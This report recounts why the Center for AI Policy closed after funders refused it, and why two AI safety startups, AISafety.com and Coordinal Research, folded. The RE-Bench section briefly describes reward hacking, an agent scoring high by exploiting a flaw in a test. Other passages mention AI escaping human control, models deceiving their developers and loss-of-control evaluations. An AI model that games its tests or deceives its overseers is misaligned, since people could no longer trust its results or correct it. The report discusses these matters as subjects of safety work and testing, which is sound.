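The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for laws against catastrophic risks from AI. It stopped work in mid-2025 because the large funders had turned it down and its money had run out, as happened to Arkose at about the same time. Its former staff have written much more than Arkose's about the underlying reasons, and they disagree. Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director, mostly blames how funders judge political work. A former researcher, who wrote a separate account later in 2025, began with a similar view but came to give the Center's own mistakes more weight.

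### From four volunteers to a staff of ten

The Center launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. It made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the original team quit soon afterwards. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder, left in the spring of 2024. Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had worked on product safety cases and advised homeless shelters on federal rules, took over the leadership after joining as legislative director. Green-Lowe still drafted the Center's legislation, reviewed other people's bills, recruited and managed the staff and, until October 2024, wrote all the funding applications.

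The Center raised money easily in 2024, and several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took 80 hours to recruit a new employee and about one hour to raise the money for that person's annual pay. The staff reached ten in January 2025 but averaged about six over the Center's life.

Green-Lowe considered the Center's 501(c)(4) status a strength because it allowed the Center to endorse candidates, which it did twice, and to ask congressional offices to support particular bills.

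### The model bill and the smaller proposals

The Center's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, first published in April 2024. It proposed licensing frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Independent auditors would examine a new system before its release. A small new federal office would check the audits and could block the release if one was inadequate.

The bill would also require the largest data centers to meet cybersecurity standards and know who their customers were, and wholesalers to report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter. Developers and users who contributed to a catastrophe could share liability for it, and groups that lost at least $1 billion could sue. The government could act immediately against an AI system that was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

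The bill did not call for a pause in AI development. When the Center's staff mentioned a pause to congressional aides, the aides stared blankly and the meeting soon ended. But Green-Lowe argued that a government that already knew where the chips and data centers were could order a pause much faster if it ever wanted one.

The Center for AI Policy released a second edition about a month before its money was due to run out. The Center's *Jason Green-Lowe* page dates the release to 29 April 2025. This edition relied more on private auditors and less on regulators to appeal to Republicans.

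Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to pass the bill soon. The plan was to have a finished text and trusted contacts ready for when a mass movement or an AI disaster made Congress want to act. Green-Lowe thought the field had missed such a chance in spring 2023, when well-known figures alarmed Congress about AI and advocates had no bill to offer. A funder would find this plan hard to assess, because most of its value depends on an event that may come years later or never. The plan also requires the organization to last, because congressional aides change jobs and forget people who stop visiting.

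The Center also worked on proposals with better prospects. Its 2025 action plan covered whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and planning requirements for frontier developers, and included a draft bill for each. The Center submitted fifteen proposals for the defense and spending bills that Congress has to pass every year.

### What two years of lobbying achieved

By its staff's count, the Center held 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached over 150 staffers. It publicly endorsed about a dozen bills and appeared in 46 mainstream media pieces. In February 2025, 14 university teams came to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to staff and one congressman, Bill Foster.

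It is unclear how many people the Center's 406 meetings reached. Green-Lowe described half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. Over roughly eight quarters, 406 meetings average about 50 a quarter, in a Congress with 535 members. The Center could therefore have met about 50 people every quarter, several hundred people once each, or something in between.

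*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that a single half-hour meeting with a busy official achieves almost nothing and that officials change their minds through repetition. The author warns readers to discount the argument accordingly, since CeSIA does this kind of work. If the argument is right, meeting 50 people eight times each would be better than meeting 400 people once.

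The strongest evidence of the Center's influence is that three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills. The edits gave a safety office more power, protected the financial independence of safety officials, or moved new powers to an agency able to use them. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because doing so would breach Washington norms, so outsiders cannot check the claim. None of the three bills passed, though that Congress passed very little legislation.

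The endorsements are easier to verify. Three offices quoted the Center in press releases, and it was the only listed endorser of a bill to improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which terrorists might use to obtain a weapon designed with AI. Nobody else would have endorsed the bill, so the Center made a difference to the public record, though not to the law. Kraus's closing newsletter for the Center, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, lists the bill among eight that the Center had endorsed and Congress had not passed.

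Asked about the Center's impact, the former researcher answered "we don't really know", but described the Center as building relationships that would have brought results later. Later events do not settle whether it had an impact. By mid-2026, according to the CeSIA head's essay, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, and the number had been doubling every five and a half months. At that rate, only eight or nine would have done so by the time the Center closed. Either the Center's meetings took effect slowly or other causes, such as progress in AI, mattered more.

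### The refusals of 2025

In May 2025 Green-Lowe announced that the Center would have to shut down unless it found money within 30 days. It had about $150,000 left and needed at least $133,000 a month, or $1.6 million a year. Its funding had fallen by more than half since 2024. Green-Lowe named eight institutions and individuals who had refused to help and wrote that none had been able to share a specific criticism.

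A representative of Manifund, one of the eight, replied that Manifund had not spoken with the Center before. Green-Lowe later published or described several other funders' answers to show how vague they were.

| Funder | Answer to the Center |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Good policy thinking, but doubts about its political aptitude and a lobbying record that was not strong enough |
| Longview Philanthropy | Good work, but more promising projects in AI policy than its donors could fund |
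| Long-Term Future Fund | A standard rejection in March 2024; a year later, one manager criticized the Center's public message |
| Macroscopic Ventures | No reason, after consulting its advisers |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several earlier grants; some of its recommenders preferred other policy groups |

These answers include criticism but no scores or targets, and Green-Lowe fairly complained that nobody had explained what would have been good enough. The LTFF manager thought the Center was blurring two problems, unreliable AI in critical systems and AI that deceives people and kills everyone, and feared that it would give up clarity for influence. Green-Lowe responded with three recent articles in which the Center had written openly about existential risk, and the manager did not address them. This exchange was in April 2025, a month before the appeal, so the claim that no funder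 had offered a specific criticism was too strong.

Open Philanthropy's doubts were more serious. It thought the Center was good at developing policy and fairly good at educating officials, both of which an ordinary charity can do. It was least impressed by the lobbying, which was the Center's reason for being a 501(c)(4).

### Hiring, direction and the founders' departure

The former researcher's first criticism is that the Center hired too quickly. Some employees did not suit their roles, and the team lacked technical expertise. A reorganization helped in some ways but left several people in the wrong jobs. Colleagues also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, which contributed to two founding members leaving early.

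Several people familiar with AI safety funding told the researcher that funders refused the Center more because of these faults than because they opposed advocacy in general. These sources are anonymous and may have heard only the funders' side. But the researcher had planned to argue that funders opposed advocacy, and changed position after talking to them. None of the sources thought the Center had done more harm than good.

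Green-Lowe's account supports part of this. When the Center offered lower salaries in 2024, it attracted candidates with "serious and obvious problems". Its executive director had never formally led an organization and was doing several jobs at once. But 80 hours per recruit does not sound careless, and by 2025 each of the three people in government relations had at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill. In a later discussion of recruitment, Green-Lowe pointed out that an organization with six months of funding and one or two posts to fill has little reason to spend dozens of hours improving its hiring process. Small organizations may therefore keep hiring badly even when their leaders know how to do it better.

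Fast growth also used up money. Green-Lowe denied that the Center had planned badly, arguing that ten people had seemed a modest size given the funding available in 2024. But the Center completed that team without any guaranteed income for 2025. If it had stayed at six people and its costs had fallen in proportion, to about $80,000 a month, it would have saved about $210,000 by early May, and its reserves would have lasted until about September. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was due to pay its next grants in September or October. A smaller Center might still have closed, but it would have heard from more funders first.

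#### What Larsen's departure may have told funders

One commenter on the appeal guessed that funders had trusted Larsen, who was well connected in AI safety, and lost interest in the Center after he left. Green-Lowe agreed, called this the most important part of the story, and argued that funders had relied "far too heavily" on one person's decision.

Green-Lowe gave two accounts of that decision. In one, Larsen lost interest mostly for private reasons. In the other, Larsen had found political change harder than expected, preferred research and writing, and was frustrated that the Center was too weak to succeed in the few years Larsen thought were left before superintelligence. The preference for research is personal, but the frustration reflects a judgment about the Center's prospects. Larsen knew the Center well, so a funder would be right to consider that judgment. Green-Lowe partly agreed,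 thinking the Center would most likely fail but that the stakes made even a small chance of success worth paying for.

The timing fits the commenter's theory only loosely, because Larsen left in spring 2024 and the Center could still afford to expand to ten people by the following January. Donors may have kept to decisions they had already made and reconsidered when the Center next applied. No funder has publicly confirmed that Larsen's departure affected its decision.

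### A higher bar for advocacy

Open Philanthropy wrote that the Center did not clear its "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. It said it set this bar because political work is sensitive and tax rules make funding for such work scarce. Green-Lowe and the former researcher were therefore right that an advocacy group faces a stricter test than a research group. Open Philanthropy also had doubts about the Center itself, but the two explanations are compatible, since the Center may have met an ordinary standard without meeting this higher one.

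Funders have reason to be cautious about advocacy, because failed research usually wastes only the grant, while failed advocacy can make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. Congress fully repeals less than one law per two-year session on average. Green-Lowe argued for lobbying Congress because federal laws last, but that also makes mistakes in them harder to correct. The former researcher suggested writing an expiry date into such laws, and pointed out that politicians would fight over AI whether or not safety advocates took part. The Center had tried to limit the partisan risk by seeking support from both parties.

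A weak group may also crowd out a better one, if an aide who has met one AI safety lobbyist refuses to see the next. The former researcher thought this effect was small and that a good first meeting makes later ones easier. Foster, for example, attended other groups' AI safety events after visiting the Center's demonstrations. But he is only one case, and a congressman who visits a demonstration of AI risks was probably already interested in the subject. The argument also holds only if the first meeting goes well, which funders doubted.

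Funders were selective, but other advocacy groups did get money. Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on a wider range of AI policy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported several 501(c)(4)s, including the youth-led group Encode. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* notes that philanthropy supported the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws, and counts that campaign among the field's most influential work.

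### What the 501(c)(4) form cost

The Center was a 501(c)(4), and foundations, corporate matching programs and donor-advised funds, which hold money already given to charity, often cannot give to such organizations. The former researcher estimated that this ruled out about 38 percent of American giving. A 501(c)(3) also risks its own tax-exempt status if it passes on too much money for lobbying, so even willing charities have to limit such grants.

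The Center ran into these limits repeatedly in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had just announced that it would restrict its grants to 501(c)(4)s. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, did not fund them. Manifund was happy to help and could commit at least $50,000, but was unsure whether it could handle the $400,000 the Center hoped to raise there.

The usual solution is to pair the 501(c)(4) with a 501(c)(3) that pays for research and education. Green-Lowe estimated that about 40 percent of the Center's work would qualify, or $640,000 of its $1.6 million annual budget. The Center had applied to set up such a partner, and a private donor had promised to support it, but the tax authorities had not yet approved the application. If the Center had applied when it was founded, it could have asked a much larger group of donors to fund the policy work that Open Philanthropy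 liked. It would still have needed nearly $1 million a year for its other work from the funders who had the most doubts about its lobbying.

### Whether funders favor research

More broadly, Green-Lowe complained that the field pays for too many researchers and too few people to promote their ideas. Green-Lowe argued this partly by analogy with house building. One surveyor can help a thousand carpenters, but five surveyors are of very little use to a single carpenter, and Green-Lowe thought AI governance had the second kind of team. The figures behind this complaint are rough.

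To compare the numbers of researchers and advocates working on US AI governance, Green-Lowe looked through organizations' websites and LinkedIn profiles in 2025 and sorted people by job title. Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. The count relied on snap judgments about who worked on AI governance and estimates of how mixed teams divided their time. Green-Lowe did not publish the list, but readers with a specific concern could ask to see it. The count excluded the Center's own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs. It also excluded the staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and British researchers whose work might apply to the United States.

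The former researcher thought five to one was more realistic but did not show a calculation. Green-Lowe's figures can produce either ratio, depending on who is counted.

| Who counts | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers credited with some part-time advocacy (Green-Lowe's rounded figures) | 180 | 65 | 2.8 |
| Main count plus the Center's ten staff, all treated as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
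| Green-Lowe's main count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Main count plus 64 researchers at three British organizations | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Main count plus the British researchers and Epoch AI's 22 staff | 288.5 | 55.75 | 5.2 |

Researchers outnumber advocates on every line of the count, so the overall finding is probably right. Nobody seems to have repeated it since. The CeSIA head's essay still used the 3.6 figure in mid-2026, although the field had changed a good deal by then.

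The claim that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy is weaker. The former researcher found less than 2 percent in publicly listed grants but assumed that funders leave many political grants off their lists. Allowing for this, the researcher was 90 percent confident that the share was between 1 and 15 percent. The headline figure comes from one unnamed person who knows AI safety funding and whose best guess was 2.5 percent. Applied to a guessed total of $800 million a year, that gives $20 million for advocacy, while the researcher's own range gives $8 million to $120 million. The estimate also covers only the kind of direct lobbying that 501(c)(4)s do and leaves out the other ways charities try to influence policy.

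Even exact figures would not prove bias, because a shortage of advocates can also result from the tax rules or a lack of people whom funders trust. Most AI safety advocates have more than ten years' experience, and the former researcher knew of more than ten fellowships for research but none that led directly into advocacy. A funder who wanted to support more lobbying might therefore struggle to find good applicants.

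Green-Lowe's best evidence of bias is the background of the funders' staff. At five large funders, Green-Lowe counted four people with a background in academic-style research for every one with experience of political advocacy, and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. One recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". People with a research background may well find research easier to judge. But bias alone doesn't explain the Center's loss of funding, since Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode didn't struggle as much.

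Some commenters suspected a financial motive, since several large donors have investments in AI companies or close ties to people who do. Jaan Tallinn's support for the Center is evidence against this, because Tallinn, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic. Another commenter, who worked in government relations, said hostile press coverage linking AI safety lobbyists to their donors might have made wealthy people more cautious, but did not know whether it had affected the Center's funders.

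#### The argument about written criteria

Before joining the Center, Green-Lowe had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which every applicant received points on a published scale. Green-Lowe thought AI safety funders should do the same, to reduce their biases and tell applicants what the funders wanted. An LTFF manager replied that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, and Green-Lowe gave several examples of mainstream foundations that did. The LTFF scores applications from –5 to +5, but each manager decides what the numbers mean.

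Another grantmaker objected that advocates would try to maximize their scores. If meetings counted, they would arrange hundreds of useless ones with junior aides. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of meetings too. That is possible in principle, but the lobbyist who attended a private meeting is the person best placed to judge it, and outsiders can check little, as the Center's three edited bills show.

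Published criteria would probably not have kept the Center open, because it would have earned no credit on a scale that rewarded laws passed, but they might have saved it time. Green-Lowe wrote that if funders had stated their expectations in 2023, the right answer might have been to turn the job down, which would have spared the movement about $2 million.

### The last month

Green-Lowe's appeal listed five possible sources of money, all uncertain and most slow. The Future of Life Institute would decide in June, and a new foundation might pay by the end of the year. Even if all five paid, the Center would barely have covered its costs for 2025. Green-Lowe also ruled out a smaller team. Two lobbyists already had to cover all of Congress and its some 250 committees and subcommittees, and they needed colleagues who could answer questions about policy, technology and public support.

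One donor took a night to decide and gave $10,000, enough to fund the Center for a little over two days. Another would contribute only if others did too, since the money would be wasted if the Center closed anyway. The Center's Manifund campaign gave donors some protection against that risk, because it would collect nothing unless it reached $50,000.

A third commenter was reluctant to give. They argued that large funders usually know more about an organization than the public does and have little to gain from criticizing it openly, so a small donor who gives after they have all declined is probably making a mistake. The commenter invited any funder who thought the Center did good work to say so. The donor who hesitated over AI Safety Support had reasoned similarly, but in that case the fund had not decided. Several funders had considered the Center and declined, which was much better evidence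 against donating.

Others asked why the Center had waited until it had 30 days left to ask the public for money. Green-Lowe replied that it had never expected to raise large sums that way and had tried it as a last resort, but conceded that an earlier post might have been wise. Before then, the Center had sent out a weekly newsletter and an annual report, and Green-Lowe had written one prospective donor a 15-page estimate of how much the Center reduced the risk of catastrophe.

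Green-Lowe encouraged staff to look for other jobs and kept some money for unused leave, unexpected bills and an operations manager to close the office in an orderly way. Staff spent their last normal week finishing what they could. Kraus reported that Claudia Wilson completed an estimate of what the model bill would cost government and companies, Joe Kwon published an article on shared standards for testing AI, and a final podcast episode was nearly ready. The former researcher compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a similar organization.

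### After the closure

The Center is legally dormant. When it ceased operations, Green-Lowe wrote that the corporation and website would stay active for the foreseeable future, and offered to return full-time if enough funding became available. Kraus thought the Center might still support some small projects and hoped to continue the newsletter privately. Green-Lowe later commented that the Center was an organization "I led" and was open to a full-time job in recruiting, which suggests that a revival was no longer the main plan.

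The former researcher wanted someone to found a "CAIP 2.0" that would speak openly about catastrophic risk and promote ambitious laws, and several people were enthusiastic. No organization is known to have taken up the documents or presented itself as the Center's successor. The CeSIA head's essay mentions none and describes the field as still lacking a way to train lobbyists.

Other groups do parts of the Center's work. The AI Policy Network has lobbied Congress since 2024 and talks openly about superintelligence, while PauseAI US combines lobbying with local campaigning. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes an organizer from Humans First, a newer political group that appeals to people's current grievances about AI as well as their fears for the future.

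Congress has also moved closer to the Center's main idea without the Center. In 2025, Green-Lowe pointed out that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had published a one-page framework for AI but never turned it into legislation. By mid-2026, they had introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to have frontier systems evaluated for loss of control before release and would penalize those who did not.

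## AISafety.com and Coordinal Research: two startups overtaken by AI progress

AI progress reduced the need for what two startups, AISafety.com and Coordinal Research, were building, whereas Arkose and the Center for AI Policy lost their funding while their work was still needed. Both startups relied on language models being unable to do certain things, and newer models could do much of this before either startup had a finished product. Their founders also admit to ordinary business mistakes, so AI progress is only part of the explanation.

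### AISafety.com and the limits of GPT-3

AISafety.com was a small Danish company whose business was unrelated to the directory and map that later used the name. In *Retrospective*, Søren Elverlin dates the idea to early 2021, when advanced AI began to look closer and Elverlin prepared to leave a comfortable software job. Elverlin did not feel competent to do technical alignment research and looked for another way to contribute and learn.

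The idea came from a reading group that discussed a proposal by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted researchers to practice on "narrowly superhuman" models, which already contain more knowledge about some task than many of their users have but do not reliably apply it. Getting such a model to do its best for the user is a small version of the problem that more powerful systems will pose. It also requires models that do useful work, which suggested a business.

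AISafety.com planned to use GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to automate office processes for companies in exchange for data for alignment research. The team was most interested in tasks that GPT-3 could not do the way an experienced employee would. For example, a customer emails to ask whether a product can arrive before a certain date. It would arrive slightly too late, so the standard answer is no, but a good employee notices that the order could be very profitable and departs from the procedure. The team could not get GPT-3 to do this.

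Elverlin theorized that such failures were symptoms of a general inability of language models to reason strategically. If so, the failures would affect estimates of when these models might become dangerous. The team hoped to find the limits of the models' strategic reasoning by automating processes that required it as well as simpler ones that did not. A commenter compared the plan to ARC Evals, which became the AI evaluation organization METR. Elverlin agreed that evaluation was one possible use of the work, and noted that real business data is much messier than ARC's tests.

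Elverlin invested about $55,000, took no salary and paid modest salaries to three colleagues, Volkan Erdogan, Timothy Aris and Robert Miles, who is known for videos about AI safety. The LTFF added $50,000, bringing the total to about $105,000 over 18 months, or less than $6,000 a month. In November 2021 the team put its chance of success at 20 percent, while the application to the LTFF gave a 60 percent chance of failure. The two estimates do not match, but both made failure more likely than success.

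Elverlin also objected on principle to advancing AI capabilities and so kept the company as quiet as possible, which made it harder to find investors and customers. One commenter thought a startup should think big and raise a lot of money because small efforts are inefficient, but that would have been hard for a company that avoided attention.

### One client, then GPT-4

In the spring of 2022, the startup found its first client through a personal contact. The client, a large company that wished to remain anonymous, paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary project, an Outlook plug-in that checked Word documents in a not quite standard format. The team used a language model only to write the code, so the project produced none of the data the team wanted. Miles no longer had a role once the startup had its client, and left on good terms. Aris left for a PhD half a year later.

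The plug-in took longer than planned, but the client was very satisfied. The full project would have used several fine-tuned GPT-3 models in stages to act on incoming emails, starting with sorting a shared mailbox and assigning its messages to staff. Early experiments suggested this was feasible. The remaining team had more trouble with ordinary software, especially Microsoft's cloud service and the standard way of granting a program access to an account. Freelancers gave mixed results and took a lot of time to manage.

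Meanwhile, the client's automation department had made itself the intermediary between AISafety.com and the software's intended users, then started a competing project. The users were enthusiastic when they saw AISafety.com's version, but the person in charge of the purchase put off a decision for a month. Elverlin correctly concluded that the client would choose its own department.

By mid-April 2023, Microsoft was also preparing to build language models into Office, and a tiny company could not expect to compete with that for long. The research had lost its purpose too, because experiments with GPT-4, released a month earlier, indicated that the odd failures had probably come from GPT-3's limited capabilities and revealed little about strategic reasoning. Cotra's proposal concerned models that could do a task but did not, whereas GPT-3 apparently lacked the ability, and a better model fixed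 the problem without any alignment research.

The loss of the client had nothing to do with GPT-4, so AISafety.com might have closed even without it. A signed contract would have saved the business, but a profitable mailbox sorter would have been of little use to AI safety, because the data Elverlin had started the company to get now looked uninteresting. Elverlin stopped business operations and expected the legal entity to turn to something else.

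### Coordinal's plan to automate safety research

Coordinal Research began two years later with a much more ambitious product. Its founder, Ronak Mehta, had a PhD in machine learning and had worked for a year as an engineer at a language model startup. In the fall of 2024, Mehta finished the MATS program, quit an engineering job and joined Catalyze Impact, an incubator for new AI safety organizations. For the application, Mehta scored possible projects against weighted criteria and rated automating safety research as important and badly neglected.

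A researcher would ask Coordinal's system in ordinary words to do a task, such as repeating a published experiment with one change. The system would set up an isolated computer, gather background material, write the code, run the experiment and return a report, with a record of every step so that a person could check the work. Its core was a scaffold, software that lets a language model use tools, split up a task and keep working for hours.

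Coordinal Research presented this to donors on Manifund as a bet on short timelines. It argued that AI companies were already using agents to speed up their own research, and that safety researchers would fall further behind unless somebody built tools for them before they were strictly needed. It planned to give access only to vetted alignment researchers, so that the system did not speed up capabilities research as well. A typical project cost about $100 in computing, without specialized processors. The team was confident that three months of work would produce results good enough to persuade larger funders.

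The pitch also listed ways the project might fail: current models might be too weak, computing might cost too much, researchers might not trust automated work, and the tools might advance AI capabilities. It did not mention that AI companies might build the same thing first. As the team expected, better models solved the first of these problems, but they also made Coordinal's scaffold less valuable.

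### $125,000 and a series of cofounders

Mehta's first partnership, formed in the incubator, ended in January 2025. Mehta then partnered with Jacques Thibodeau, an independent researcher who had also been through MATS. They spent much of the next few months applying unsuccessfully for grants from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the British research agency ARIA and the Foresight Institute. People who saw the prototype at a conference that spring were interested but not amazed.

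In April a funder who had turned both of them down came back after a chance reintroduction at a shared office. Mehta spent about three hours writing the funder a single email, and it worked. Mehta's Manifund page lists about $40,000 in several donations and another $85,000 roughly three months later.

The founders had planned a nonprofit but kept changing their minds. They were frustrated with how slowly grantmakers answered and thought investors might be faster. Eventually Mehta spent a day setting up a Delaware corporation, which the two owned equally. The $125,000 became an investment under a "simple agreement for future equity", which gives the investor shares when the company next sells shares at a set price. The investor could also claim any better terms that Coordinal offered to later investors. If anyone bought the company, Manifund would return the donors' share of the proceeds to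 their accounts for further giving.

Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* argues that investments suit companies better than grants do because investments encourage financial discipline. It mentions deals of $350,000 and $400,000 with other startups. Coordinal's deal was about a third of that size.

More than half of the $125,000 went to computing and contractors. That left the two founders at most $62,500, or about $5,200 each per month before tax for six months in the San Francisco Bay Area. Mehta had been spending about $5,000 a month of personal savings, so waiting through one six-month grant cycle cost around $30,000. The founders also each spent close to $2,000 a month on AI tools while they experimented. Mehta later estimated that the work amounted to three jobs, which would have cost nearly $1 million a year at industry rates, so $125,000 would have covered about six weeks.

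The founders were frugal and took on too many projects. They taught workshops on AI coding tools to MATS participants, with little success, and built two products at the same time. In September they joined an accelerator, where they tried to sell tools for overseeing AI agents. Other safety startups there had found that investors mostly wanted security products, and that to raise a lot of money they had to give up much of their original safety goal.

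Mehta and Thibodeau parted in October 2025. Mehta began working with a new partner, Leo, in November and ended that partnership in late January 2026. Mehta counts these as the two cofounder splits, leaving out the one from the incubator. Both were amicable. Mehta showed the account to both former partners before publishing it but did not explain in it what had gone wrong. Even an amicable split takes time when the company is equally owned, and the second also required agreements about pay and who owned the code.

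### What the RE-Bench scores measured

Mehta then made a final push alone, aiming to finish a web application that any safety researcher could use and to score well on RE-Bench, which would show that the scaffold worked.

METR built RE-Bench to measure how well AI agents do the engineering side of AI research. It has seven open-ended tasks, such as fine-tuning a small language model or making a program run faster on a graphics processor. Each task comes with working but mediocre code, which the agent has to improve as much as it can. As Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains, the tasks use different units, so METR converts each result to a common scale:

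normalized score = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (human expert's result − starting result)

An agent scores 0 on a task if it improves nothing and 1 if it matches the human reference. The overall score is the average across the tasks, and Epoch AI estimates the highest achievable average at about 1.82.

Over about a month, Mehta ran the full set of tasks some 17 times and single tasks another 77 times, fixing faults in the scaffold as he went. With outliers removed, the average rose from 0.547 to 1.624. Every run used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, so the gain came from the software around it. The computing cost about $30,000, partly because limits on Coordinal's Amazon account kept the startup from using free credits there.

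| System | Date | RE-Bench average |
|---|---|---|
| Best published result (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | End of 2024 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google's figure | November 2025 | 1.04 |
| Coordinal, start of the final push | Early 2026 | 0.547 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 1.27 |
| Coordinal, a month later | Early 2026 | 1.624 |

The result is impressive for one tired person, with some reservations. Mehta confirmed that six of the seven tasks gave real results on every run, without technical faults or "reward hacking", in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. The seventh may have distorted the average. Mehta also reported that three tasks ended significantly above the human reference. If the other four had scored exactly 1, those three would have needed to average 2.46, but the three highest ceilings in Epoch AI's estimate average only 2.28. Either some of the other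 four also beat the reference by a fair margin, the ceilings are too low, or a faulty score raised the average.

Mehta saw little point in pursuing the result because newer model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models, already matched or beat it. Google's cards do not, though Mehta may have had another company's in mind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a score of 1.27, and its May *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) refers back to those tests without a new score. The figures are also not strictly comparable, because Google leaves out two tasks that need internet access and gives the model 16 two-hour attempts, counting the best one on most tasks, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

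The trend still supports Mehta. The best published score doubled between the end of 2024 and February 2026, and Coordinal had competitors its own size. In November 2025, two months before Mehta's push began, Intology (2025), a small San Francisco startup, announced that its system had outperformed human experts on RE-Bench with equal resources.

Even a high score on RE-Bench would not have shown that an agent could carry out a research project or choose one worth doing. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's seven tasks are unusually clean, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

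### The failed demonstration and the refusal

In mid-February, Mehta showed the web application to a friend. It more or less worked, and a user could log in, paste a document into a box and start a project. But the friend could not figure out the interface. It had too many settings, it was unclear how large a project should be, and Mehta had not prepared a tutorial.

The score showed that the agent could improve a program once somebody had defined the task and a way to measure progress. In the demonstration, the friend had to supply the task and did not know how. Mehta had meant the box to accept anything, so it gave a new user no guidance. After 18 months and about 350,000 lines of code, Coordinal did not have a product that a stranger could use.

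Mehta was burnt out by then and decided to stop unless someone funded the work. Coefficient Giving was still a possible funder. It had been talking to Mehta since December and had asked for a budget for an organization that would automate the replication of research. Mehta asked for $1 million for one year, including $250,000 for computing. The remaining $750,000 would pay for three engineers or researchers, contractors equivalent to two full-time staff, and a half-time operations chief, or about $136,000 per full-time position.

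Coefficient Giving said no in April 2026, citing too little research experience. Mehta had a doctorate and had been through MATS, but Coordinal had published no research made with its own system. METR did not follow up on the RE-Bench results, and Mehta later applied for a job there but did not get past the work trial.

Coordinal is now dormant. The company, its code and the investment agreement still exist, and the agreement's terms will apply if Mehta revives it.

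### Whether large labs build the tools anyway

Mehta's first lesson is that an outside group can rarely make a lasting difference with safety tools, because AI companies and makers of agent software soon build most of them. Coordinal's history supports this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overtook an early version of the scaffold. A program Mehta wrote for running several agents side by side became, in effect, a standard feature, and other companies released oversight tools similar to Coordinal's. Coordinal's larger ambition faced competition too. In April 2026, the month of the refusal, Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, about using language models to do alignment research.

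Other outside tools have done better. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes Neuronpedia, a free platform for studying what happens inside AI models, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Joseph Bloom released SAE Lens, a software library for similar work, and collaborated with DeepMind. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. METR built RE-Bench, which Google adopted for its own safety assessments.

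Manifund was raising money when it published these examples and had funded all of them except RE-Bench, so it had reason to pick successes. But the examples still show that outside tools can last. AI companies sell coding agents, so they improve them as fast as they can. They gain much less from building a public platform for interpretability research, and a test of a company's model is more credible when an outsider designs it. Mehta's claim holds for tools like Coordinal's, which were close to the companies' main product, but it is too broad to cover the others.

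If Coordinal had given safety researchers a working agent six months before they could buy one, the effort might have been worthwhile even though the software was soon obsolete. Coordinal used this reasoning in its pitch, but it depended on people using the system during those six months, and Coordinal never reached that stage.

### When a small grant does harm

Mehta also suggested that grants "below the threshold of the work" may do more harm than good, because they keep founders going without giving them enough money to do what they set out to do. This wastes the funder's money and keeps founders from other work that might have helped the field.

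In a hypothetical example, a founder's work in another job would be worth $200,000 a year to the field. A $125,000 grant that keeps the founder on a struggling project for a year would then cost the field $325,000. If the finished project would be worth $3 million, the grant is worth making only if it raises the chance of finishing by at least about 11 percentage points. A small grant may well not raise it that much if the project needs $1 million a year.

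Many small grants have worked, though. The largest success on Manifund's list is Timaeus, which studies how abilities develop inside AI models during training. It started with $143,000 in 2023, slightly more than Coordinal received, and later merged with another organization that received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Neuronpedia's first funding was $2,500. Rob Long received $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness and later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk grew from a part-time operation to five full-time staff after grants of $38,000.

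These successes are consistent with Mehta's claim, because in most of them the money was enough for the next piece of work. Long needed enough to cover five weeks. ChinaTalk's whole budget had been $35,000 a year. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where*, Timaeus began as a six-month research project. Coordinal received about as much but tried to build a cloud platform that needed a whole team.

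The grants may also have mattered less than they seem to. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* acknowledges that the Timaeus team would probably have found other funding anyway. A list of successes also leaves out people who stayed on a failing project for another year because of a small grant, which is the harm Mehta described, and nobody has published a count of those cases.

Small early grants can also prompt other funders to give, an advantage missing from Mehta's argument. Funders often wait for each other to move first, a habit Manifund calls "funder chicken". Coordinal's first $40,000 may have made the next $85,000 easier to get.

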